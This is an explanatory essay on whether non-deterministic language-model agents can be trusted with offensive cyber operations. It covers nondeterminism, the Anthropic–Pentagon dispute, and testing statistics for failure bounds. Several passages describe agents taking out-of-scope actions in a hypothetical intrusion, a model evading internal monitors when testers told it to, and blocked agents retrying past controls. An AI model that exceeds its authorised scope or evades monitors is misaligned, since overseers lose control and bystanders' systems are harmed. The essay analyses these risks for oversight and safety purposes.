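# Should non-deterministic AI systems be trusted with offensive cyber operations and other high-stakes capabilities?

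## The argument and the operations it concerns

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text that generates new text in response to input. Language models are non-deterministic, which means the same model can give different outputs each time it runs on the same visible input. This matters little for a chatbot, but developers now connect models to tools that let them act, and armed forces have begun to use them in offensive cyber operations. These operations involve entering someone else's computer system without the owner's permission to spy on, alter, disable or destroy it. Some people conclude that a system that may act differently next time should have no control over such operations. Others answer that rivals will use these systems anyway, and that suitable safeguards can make up for the models' shortcomings.

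### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. At each step, the model receives a text containing the task and a record of the steps so far, and it produces more text, which may include a command. An ordinary program outside the model runs the command and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. The model can act on networks and anything else outside it only through this program, which is why many proposals for control apply at that point.

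The loop also makes variation matter more. Each command depends on the results of earlier ones, so a single different command can lead two runs from the same instruction to quite different outcomes. Errors also accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing something its operator did not authorise, and that the steps are independent. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative and real steps are not independent, but a failure rate that sounds tolerable for single answers may be intolerable for a long task.

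In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts of a case about military use that language models can produce responses that conflict with the goals of the people who trained them, and that this risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

### One operation, stage by stage

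Security specialists divide a cyber operation into a sequence of phases called the kill chain. Three broad stages are enough to show where the risky decisions occur. In a hypothetical case, a military command wants to shut down a server that another state's hackers use to run attacks. Before the operation starts, the command sets its scope, meaning the targets, methods and times it authorises.

The first stage is access, which means getting into a computer that offers a way towards the server. A person or an AI system has to decide whose computer it is and whether the evidence for that is good enough. An address the hackers used last week may since have been reassigned to someone uninvolved, such as a dentist. A clumsy entry can also alert the other side and give away a method that took months to prepare.

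The agent then moves from the first computer towards the server, often through machines whose owners have no part in the conflict. For each new machine, it must again work out who owns it, and also what the machine is doing for other people. The quickest route may pass through a machine outside the scope, and entering it would be an out-of-scope action, meaning an action by an agent that its operator did not authorise. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, discusses this stage in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. He grants that an agent might well hit its target, but asks whether it would take down an American water utility on the way because the adversary had staged its operation there.

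In the last stage, the effect, the agent copies, alters, disables or deletes something. It has to decide whether this is the right server, what else depends on it, how much damage is enough and when to stop. In the invented case, a human check just before this stage would come after the agent had already entered the dentist's computer and the water utility's.

### Why mistakes cost more here

When most software fails, its own users notice and can restart it or restore a backup. The people an offensive operation harms by mistake usually have no connection to it. They do not know it is under way and have nobody to contact. The operator cannot always undo the harm, because deleted data may have no backup, and restoring a hospital's systems after a day does not reverse any harm to patients during the outage.

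NotPetya is the standard example of a cyber operation spreading beyond its target. In June 2017 this destructive program struck organisations in Ukraine and within hours reached companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about ten billion dollars. NotPetya was ordinary code with fixed instructions and no AI, so the case also shows that a repeatable program can still have consequences its makers cannot predict.

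Two further problems concern responsibility more than damage. The first is that a state that finds an intruder in its power grid often cannot tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack, and it cannot know that an agent entered by mistake. It may respond as if the other government had chosen to intrude. The second is that entering someone else's computer is a crime in most countries unless a legal authority covers it. Military and intelligence services act under authorisations with limits, so an agent that leaves its scope acts without permission, even if no harm follows.

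### The argument in premises

The argument against giving such operations to language models runs as follows.

1. A language model can give different outputs when run again on the same visible input.
2. Because its outputs vary, nobody can predict what it will do on a given occasion.
3. Whatever controls a powerful action, one whose errors are grave and hard to undo, must be predictable.
4. So a language model should not control powerful actions.

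The conclusion follows if "predict" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, which is doubtful. Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about the exact output of a single run, but a commander needs confidence that the agent will stay within its scope, whichever commands it issues. Someone who cannot predict the next roll of a die can still predict that it will not be a seven. For the argument to work, premise 2 would have to say that variation prevents even this looser kind of prediction. Whether it does depends on how models behave, and the fact that their outputs vary is not enough to settle it.

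One difficulty with premise 3 is that people are not repeatable either. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, touched on this in the Tom's Hardware report. He said armies trust a nineteen-year-old corporal with live ammunition because the corporal knows enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn't do that", and that public AI technology has no such knowledge at present. Marcellino comes close to the argument's conclusion without using its premises, since he objects that the models lack judgement, and a perfectly repeatable model could also lack it.

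Then there is the word "control" in the conclusion. A model that merely proposes an action, while something else determines whether the action happens, does not control it in the full sense. The usual answers to the argument all work on this gap:

- A human approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait until a person permits the proposed action.
- A deterministic wrapper is ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules.
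- Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools, data and network access that its task needs.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Technical work on how models generate text tests premise 1 and part of premise 2. Statistical testing also bears on premise 2, because a tester who has watched enough runs may be able to predict a failure rate without predicting any single run. Records of agents in everyday use can serve the same purpose if someone has counted the failures. Experiments on human approval, fixed rules and limited permissions test premise 3, because if those controls hold, an action could be safe even though the model that proposed it is unpredictable. When agents have attacked systems outside their task, investigators can establish what happened and which control failed. Their findings count for or against premises 2 and 3, though a single incident doesn't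 establish a failure rate. Threat reports on attackers who use agents bear mainly on the case for use. Government documents show which states accept premise 3 in practice, but their acceptance doesn't prove it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known refusal on grounds of reliability concerned weapons and came from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude and had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

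Anthropic's chief executive gave its reasons publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they would need do not exist yet. He left open their future use and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

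Amodei's claim is weaker than the four-step argument. He did not mention non-determinism, and better engineering could address his concerns and change the answer, whereas premise 3 as it stands would exclude any model that stayed unpredictable. His statement is also limited as evidence because he published no failure rates with it. It still deserves some weight, since it is a manufacturer's warning about its own product, made at the risk of a contract worth up to 200 million dollars.

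Anthropic did not extend the refusal to hacking. Amodei listed cyber operations among the work for which the military already used Claude, and a day later Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supported all lawful national-security uses apart from the company's two exceptions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for military customers expressly permitted offensive cyber operations as of January 2026. The company may have thought that a person would supervise such operations, or that errors in them would seldom kill, but its public statements do not make clear which. Anyone who cites the refusal as an argument against AI in cyber operations is going further than Anthropic did.

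The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but told it that other vendors had not raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied that the department wanted "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was harsher in the posts that gave Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) its title.

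Parnell's denial and Amodei's refusal sound compatible, but the Pentagon's definitions may be one reason the two sides did not agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out those definitions. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a human is in the loop if a person selects the targets, on the loop if a person can watch and halt the weapon, and out of the loop if the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for all three. A commander who assesses the situation and then releases a fully autonomous weapon can meet that requirement. So a weapon may have human involvement in the Pentagon's sense and still be the kind that Amodei would not supply.

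On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department later labelled the company a supply chain risk. In the lawsuits that followed, the unpredictability of language models became an argument against the vendor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes a hearing at which Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The department's fear was the reverse of Amodei's. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that lives could be lost. A fixed rule that stops an agent from doing too much does not stop it from failing its operator by doing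 too little.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic and called the measures "illegal and baseless". It recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the judges' worry, if sound, applies to every supplier. It also recorded Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and cannot change on its own. Differences between runs are therefore separate from the gradual "drift" that Michael had alleged. In September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a different statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law depended on what Anthropic does, not why. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit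 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in late November that it probably would.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took a position between the two sides in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He would have the government accredit a model only for a specific use, after statistical tests under the conditions of that mission, and never for general use. Narrow agents or ordinary functions that have passed such tests would do the work, and the general model would at most direct the workflow. He accepts that outputs vary but denies that this rules out useful prediction, which directly challenges premise 2. It is less clear whether his approach suits cyber operations, because a tester can reproduce the conditions of image analysis fairly well, but an adversary's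 network is inherently unfamiliar to the tester.

### The case for use

Officials who favour using AI agents in cyber operations point mainly to the threat from adversaries. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that hostile actors may use the technology whatever rules the United States adopts, and that fear should not keep US operators from using it. (Pugh spoke of "SI", for super intelligence, the term that US executive-branch documents have used for AI since 2026.) Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said in TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* that the Army runs and defends its network at human speed, while its adversaries act "at machine speed".

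Rey was talking about defence, where the case is easier to make. A defender cannot choose when an attack comes and may have only minutes to respond, whereas an attacker normally chooses the moment and can wait for a person's approval, at least until defenders notice the intrusion and begin to react. Pugh's argument supports having agents but doesn't establish how much they should do unsupervised.

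Scale is the other attraction. Training an operator takes years, while copying an agent takes almost no time, so a small staff could work on many networks at once. However, the copies share their faults, so the same error may occur in all of them at once, which is called a correlated failure. In a report that predates today's agents, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that conventional automation already met the aims of most attackers, and that machine learning was too complex and needed too much data to appeal to many of them. It added that this might change if the techniques became more accessible, which they since have.

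The bluntest statement of the case came from Hegseth, in the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In a passage that Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reproduces, he told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model follows its makers' and users' intentions. This rejects premise 3 outright, because it treats unpredictability as a risk to weigh against delay rather than a bar to use. Weighing the two requires an estimate of both risks, and the second depends heavily on which controls surround the agent and how much they slow it down. Making an agent wait for a person, for example, loses some of the speed that was the reason for using it.

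## Where the randomness comes from and what it implies

A language model's outputs do vary, so the argument's first premise is correct. The variation has two sources. One is a deliberate random draw, which an operator can turn off. The other is a side effect of the way computers add numbers, and it remains when the draw is off.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

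pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

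Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 per cent, and the second has 27 per cent. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the logits to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88 and 12 per cent. At 0.1, the second token comes up about once in 22,000 draws. The formula is undefined at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

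Temperature changes how often the less favoured token appears, but not which token is favoured. If the token with logit 2 begins a command outside the agent's scope, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of that command from 73 to 88 per cent. Less randomness makes the agent more consistent, which is an improvement only if the behaviour it favours is acceptable.

The random draws come from a program that computes its entire sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who fixes the seed can in principle repeat the draws.

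### Why temperature zero still varies

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same input often gives different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, has to be rounded. The order of addition therefore matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. The lab summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

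Each logit is computed from a great many such sums, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this mainly to batch size. To save time, a server groups requests from several users and processes them together, and the programs that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the group. The number of other people using the server at that moment can thus change the last digits of a user's logits. The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests would give the same set of answers, but each user sees only their own request and not the others that affect the result. Another common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, work on many parts of a sum at once and add whichever part finishes first. The lab rejects this as the main cause because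 the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical results every time.

A change in the last digits usually makes no difference. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and every later token depends on the ones before it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a 2025 paper by Yuan, Li and colleagues for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes two runs on the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the two answers differed from that point on.

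To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same request at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The lab then replaced the arithmetic programs with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

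The fix slows the server down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests with its ordinary programs, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took roughly 60 per cent longer than the ordinary programs, but that gap may shrink because the lab had not tried hard to optimise the new programs.

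Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. One was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, leaving more room for a small difference to grow. In the common 16-bit format BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, this model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000 tokens. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits, both figures fell to zero.

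The 9-point figure is the worst case in the study. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth more than 3 points. The other three models varied by 2 to 5 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's outputs diverged on over 90 per cent of the questions in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32, but its accuracy on that set had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

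FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which takes a third less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4 per cent. They did not test models above 70 billion parameters, so their figures may not carry over to the largest systems. Differences between chips are harder to remove than differences in batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab's programs give identical results only within one type of GPU, and proposes restricting the arithmetic to one standardised operation so that every type gives the same bits.

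So premise 1 is true of language models as companies normally run them, but the non-determinism results from a choice about speed and cost. Operators can largely get the same output for the same input if they want it. If non-determinism were the whole objection, running the model somewhat more slowly would resolve it. Few people who worry about AI agents in other states' networks would be satisfied with that, which suggests they are worried about something else.

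Even with the fix, an agent would not always act the same way, because its input includes the results of its own commands. A remote machine may respond a second later than before, or its owner may have changed a password overnight. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical case of two allied vehicles with the same model, rules and verified information. Each must receive the result of a local check before it passes on a sensor track. One vehicle's computer gets the result in time, but the other's is under heavier load, misses the deadline and follows its fallback procedure. The vehicles act differently even though neither has been hacked and both run approved code. The problem is larger in an offensive operation because the other side controls most of the conditions.

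### Repeatable, predictable, correct, bounded

People who call a system "deterministic" as praise often have one of four different properties in mind:

- A repeatable system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
- A predictable system is one about which somebody can say something useful in advance, with known accuracy.
- A correct system gives the right output for the task.
- A bounded system stays within limits that somebody fixed in advance, or exceeds them no more often than a known rate.

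A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A stopped clock is repeatable and predictable, but it is wrong nearly all day. NotPetya carried out the same fixed instructions wherever it ran, but nothing limited where it spread.

A random procedure can also have a strict limit on its probability of error. Encryption software needs very large prime numbers, and it commonly finds them by picking a large odd number n at random and checking it with the Miller-Rabin test. Each round of the test writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, with d odd, and picks a random base a from 1 to n − 1. The number passes if aᵈ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, or if any of the first s terms in the sequence aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on leaves a remainder of n − 1. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number (one with smaller factors) passes with at most a quarter of them. For n = 9, only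 bases 1 and 8 pass, which is exactly a quarter of the eight. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 10 rounds and less than one in a trillion for 20.

The test is not repeatable, since a composite number may pass one round and fail the next. It is still safe enough to protect bank transfers. Always using the same short list of bases would make it repeatable but could weaken it, because someone who knows the list can construct a composite number that passes the test for every base on it.

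This shows that a random procedure can be trusted with something important, but it is much weaker evidence for trusting language models. The bound on Miller-Rabin's error comes from a theorem that covers every composite number, and the error shrinks with each round because the software picks a new random base. No such theorem exists for language models. Asking a model the same question 20 times doesn't shrink the error in the same way either, because a model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it in most of its answers.

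A repeatable system is not necessarily safe, either. An ordinary image classifier, a neural network that labels photographs, involves no sampling and can return the same label for the same picture every time. Researchers showed more than a decade ago that changing a picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make such a classifier mislabel it, and the wrong label is just as repeatable as the original one. Repeatability only means that the same input produces the same output. An agent in an unfamiliar computer network almost never meets the same input twice, so its safety depends on what it does with inputs that nobody has tried.

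Eurasia Review argues that military testers should check whether a system stays within its limits, not whether its text matches between runs, because a system can repeat a wrong decision perfectly. An agent may word a report differently or rank two acceptable routes in a different order, but it should never gain a permission merely because a check timed out. This standard seems right for cyber operations too, where two different sequences of commands can both stay within scope.

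### The argument restated

Premise 2 is the one that fails as stated. It holds that nobody can predict what a model will do because its outputs vary, but in the experiments, all 1,000 answers about Feynman gave his birthday as 11 May 1918, and both versions of his birthplace were true, since Queens is part of New York City. A reader could have predicted these facts but not the wording. The reasoning model's score on 500 problems was also steady, so its average performance was predictable.

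These results concern harmless questions and average scores, so they don't show that models are safe. The danger in an offensive operation lies in rare actions with grave effects. Variation matters here because a tester can miss a rare action. If the eight "New York City" answers had been out-of-scope actions, someone who ran the test 50 times would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

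The argument becomes stronger if it drops non-determinism altogether:

1. Nobody can say in advance how often, or how far, an agent built on a language model will exceed its limits in conditions that nobody has tested.
2. Whatever controls a powerful action must have a bound of that kind.
3. So, until somebody supplies the bound, a language model should not control powerful actions.

This version of the argument, like Marcellino's and Amodei's objections, applies equally to a model that gives the same output on every run. The word "until" makes its conclusion conditional, so supporters of AI agents can answer it with evidence. They can measure failure rates, or they can place fixed rules outside the model so that the bound applies to the whole system even if the model's output varies.

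How much an operator should care about the missing bound depends on who bears the consequences of errors. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that variation helps attackers. An attacker can ask for twenty versions of a message, use the best and lose nothing by discarding the rest, whereas a defender whose system isolates the wrong computer has caused an outage. This is convincing for criminals and for drafts that a person reads before use. But a military command that must stay within a legal authorisation resembles the defender in this respect, even though it is attacking, because its agent cannot discard an action it has already taken on a stranger's machine, and the command will have to answer for it.

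### People are not deterministic either

The essay also makes the most common reply to the argument, which is that organisations already trust human analysts with serious decisions, even though analysts get tired, miss signals and disagree about the same alert. It argues that determinism was never the real standard, and that behaviour should be "bounded, testable, auditable, and safe" whether a person or a model is deciding.

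This reply succeeds against the original argument, because if premise 3 requires repeatability, it excludes every human operator as well as the models. The reply is weaker against the restated version, since armies and intelligence services have long experience of keeping human behaviour within limits, and some of their methods don't work on models.

Accountability is one of them. A human operator knows that entering the wrong computer can lead to discipline or prosecution, and investigators can ask what the operator believed at the time. Punishment does not deter a model, and its account of its own reasons may not match the process that produced the action. A common response is that the commander who deployed the agent is responsible, as with any other weapon. That is fair only if the commander could have known roughly what the agent would do, and according to the restated argument, commanders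 lack that knowledge.

Orders also leave a great deal unsaid, and people with similar upbringing and training tend to fill the gaps in similar ways. A trained operator knows to keep out of a hospital's systems on the way to a target without being told, and Marcellino credited his nineteen-year-old corporal with this sort of knowledge. US agencies seem unwilling to assume that agents have it. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train and test capable agents. It counts a significant uninstructed action as an incident if it compromises the operator's policies, whether explicit or implicit. It also advises operators to spell out the task's scope and restrictions, and to design controls on the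 assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Language models have absorbed some of this background from the vast amount of human writing they learn from, but testing is needed to establish how far it guides them in an unfamiliar network.

The counter-reply that seems hardest to answer is that copies of a model can have correlated failures. Suppose a hundred human operators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a certain kind of situation. On average one of them gets it wrong, and the other ninety-nine may notice. A hundred copies of a model can have the same average error rate, but if they share one flaw, all hundred fail together in 1 per cent of situations. A repeatable model makes this worse, because identical copies given identical inputs fail in exactly the same way.

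Developing systems separately reduces the problem less than one might hope. Eurasia Review describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The programs were conventional software, so the result can't be used to estimate how often language models fail together. But it shows that a second system's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even when different people built that system. Agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence still, because the copies were not developed independently.

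People also forgive human mistakes more readily than automated ones. The blog essay's example is Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that lost its California permit after one of its cars was involved in a 2023 accident that seriously injured a pedestrian. Accidents involving human drivers kill tens of thousands of people in the United States each year. The essay grants that this double standard is not entirely irrational, because automation multiplies mistakes along with everything else. A fair comparison would need error rates for people and agents on the same operations, which the essay does not give.

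### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability makes an agent easier to investigate and repair, though it doesn't make the agent safe. An engineer who can rerun a failure exactly can change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the instructions, and see whether the failure disappears.

Repeatability also helps with regression tests, in which developers rerun old cases after every change to check that nothing has broken. If a repeatable system gives a different result, the change must have caused it, whereas a difference in a non-repeatable system may be noise. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 9 points, a developer cannot tell from one run whether a 5-point gain is real. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise researchers either to use FP32 for single greedy runs or to average over many sampled runs and report the spread.

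The lack of repeatability affects investigators most. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a 14 May workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. One finding, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, was that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents difficult to reproduce. This is practitioners' experience and not a measurement, but it is what the laboratory experiments would lead us to expect. The October guidance also cites agents' "nondeterministic nature" and their capacity to act on their own as reasons why established security practice needs additions.

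Good records can make up for part of this. A complete log of an agent's commands and their results shows what it did without anyone having to run the model again. To replay the run, investigators also need the exact configuration, which Eurasia Review lists as model and software versions, numerical precision, chip and driver versions, permissions and fallback rules. But MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. This tension would be acute for a secret operation against another state, because the log that explains a mistake also describes the access and methods used.

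Replay has a further limit in offensive work. If investigators feed a repeatable model the responses that the adversary's machines gave the first time, it will repeat its original actions. But if they change the instructions to test whether the agent would have stayed within its scope, it may issue a new command. The log holds no response to that command, and the investigators cannot go back into the adversary's network to get one.

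## How much testing would justify trust

The restated argument requires a bound on how often an agent exceeds its limits. The obvious way to get one is to run the agent many times and count the failures, and simple arithmetic gives the number of runs needed.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose an agent leaves its scope with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all stay within scope is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs wants to know which values of p remain plausible. By convention, statisticians rule out a value if it would have produced such a record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the boundary lies where

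(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the value of ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to claim that an agent fails less than once in 100 runs, and about 30,000 to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. Even then the claim may be wrong, because an agent that does fail once in 10,000 runs would pass the 30,000-run test one time in twenty.

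If one run fails during the test, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. If the developers respond by changing the model or its instructions, they have a new system and must start the count again.

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a monitor detects only half of the out-of-scope actions, 30,000 runs with no detected failures support a bound of one in 5,000, not one in 10,000. The test runs also have to resemble the real operations, which is much harder to arrange than a large number of runs.

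### Long tasks and imperfect controls

Because errors accumulate over a task, a limit on the error rate per step must be very strict to be useful. If each independent step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole task to one in 10,000, the rate per step would have to be about one in ten million. Showing this would require 30 million clean steps, the same amount of testing as 30,000 clean tasks of 1,000 steps each, so testing single steps instead of whole tasks does not reduce the work.

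A control outside the model greatly reduces the risk. Suppose a human approval gate or a deterministic wrapper misses 5 per cent of harmful actions. The chance that a harmful action gets through at a given step is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005, and the risk over 1,000 steps falls from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. This is a good reason to think that an unreliable model could be part of a reasonably reliable system.

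The multiplication is only correct if the control's misses are independent of the model's errors. In general,

P(harm) = P(model error) × P(control misses it, given that error)

The second factor is the control's miss rate for the errors this model makes in this operation. Testers usually measure its miss rate on known bad actions instead. If the control misses half of the real errors, the risk over 1,000 steps is 39 per cent.

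The real miss rate is probably higher, for several reasons. In the first section's invented operation, an old record may still list the dentist's address as the hackers'. If so, the agent will choose that computer, an officer who checks the same record will approve the entry, and a fixed rule that uses the same list will allow it. A checker that is another language model with similar training may also share the agent's blind spots. And a blocked agent may try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 attempts give the agent a better than even chance of getting through at least once.

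The agent can also influence what a monitor sees. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Dependence can also help the operator, because an engineer who knows a model's typical errors can build a control to catch them. Either way, somebody has to measure the model and the control together.

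### Two papers from 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common requirement for such systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a system meets this requirement. That would take over 300,000 years on one computer, or over 300 years on a thousand.

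Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find and fix faults, but they showed that these models also need far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and let them vote, which works only if the programs fail independently. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's had already cast doubt on that independence. Butler and Finelli added that nobody could confirm it by experiment at such low failure rates, because observing such rare joint failures takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Their point applies to an agent and its control. An engineer can measure the failure rate of each and multiply the two, but verifying the product requires testing the agent and control together, and the number of clean runs needed is again 3 divided by the combined rate.

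Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If the tester initially treats every rate as equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

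t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so on this evidence alone, a system that has run perfectly for a year has only an even chance of running perfectly for another. The same formula works approximately for separate runs. A commander who wants a 99 per cent chance that the next 100 operations will all be clean needs about 9,900 clean runs first.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other evidence, such as models of a system's structure or a record of good engineering practice, could make up for the limits of testing. They found that combining such evidence with tests raises the justifiable level of reliability, but not by enough. In their view, no method then existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

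Both papers concern requirements far stricter than a military command is likely to set for a cyber operation. Armies accept failure rates in their weapons that no airline would tolerate, and testing can feasibly support a claim of one unauthorised entry in 1,000 operations. The 1993 warning about independence still applies, as does the observation that a long clean record supports a much weaker prediction than people tend to assume.

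### Whether agents complete the task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results from several sets of repeated runs in which cyber agents attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

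AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes the first complete solution of the range. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

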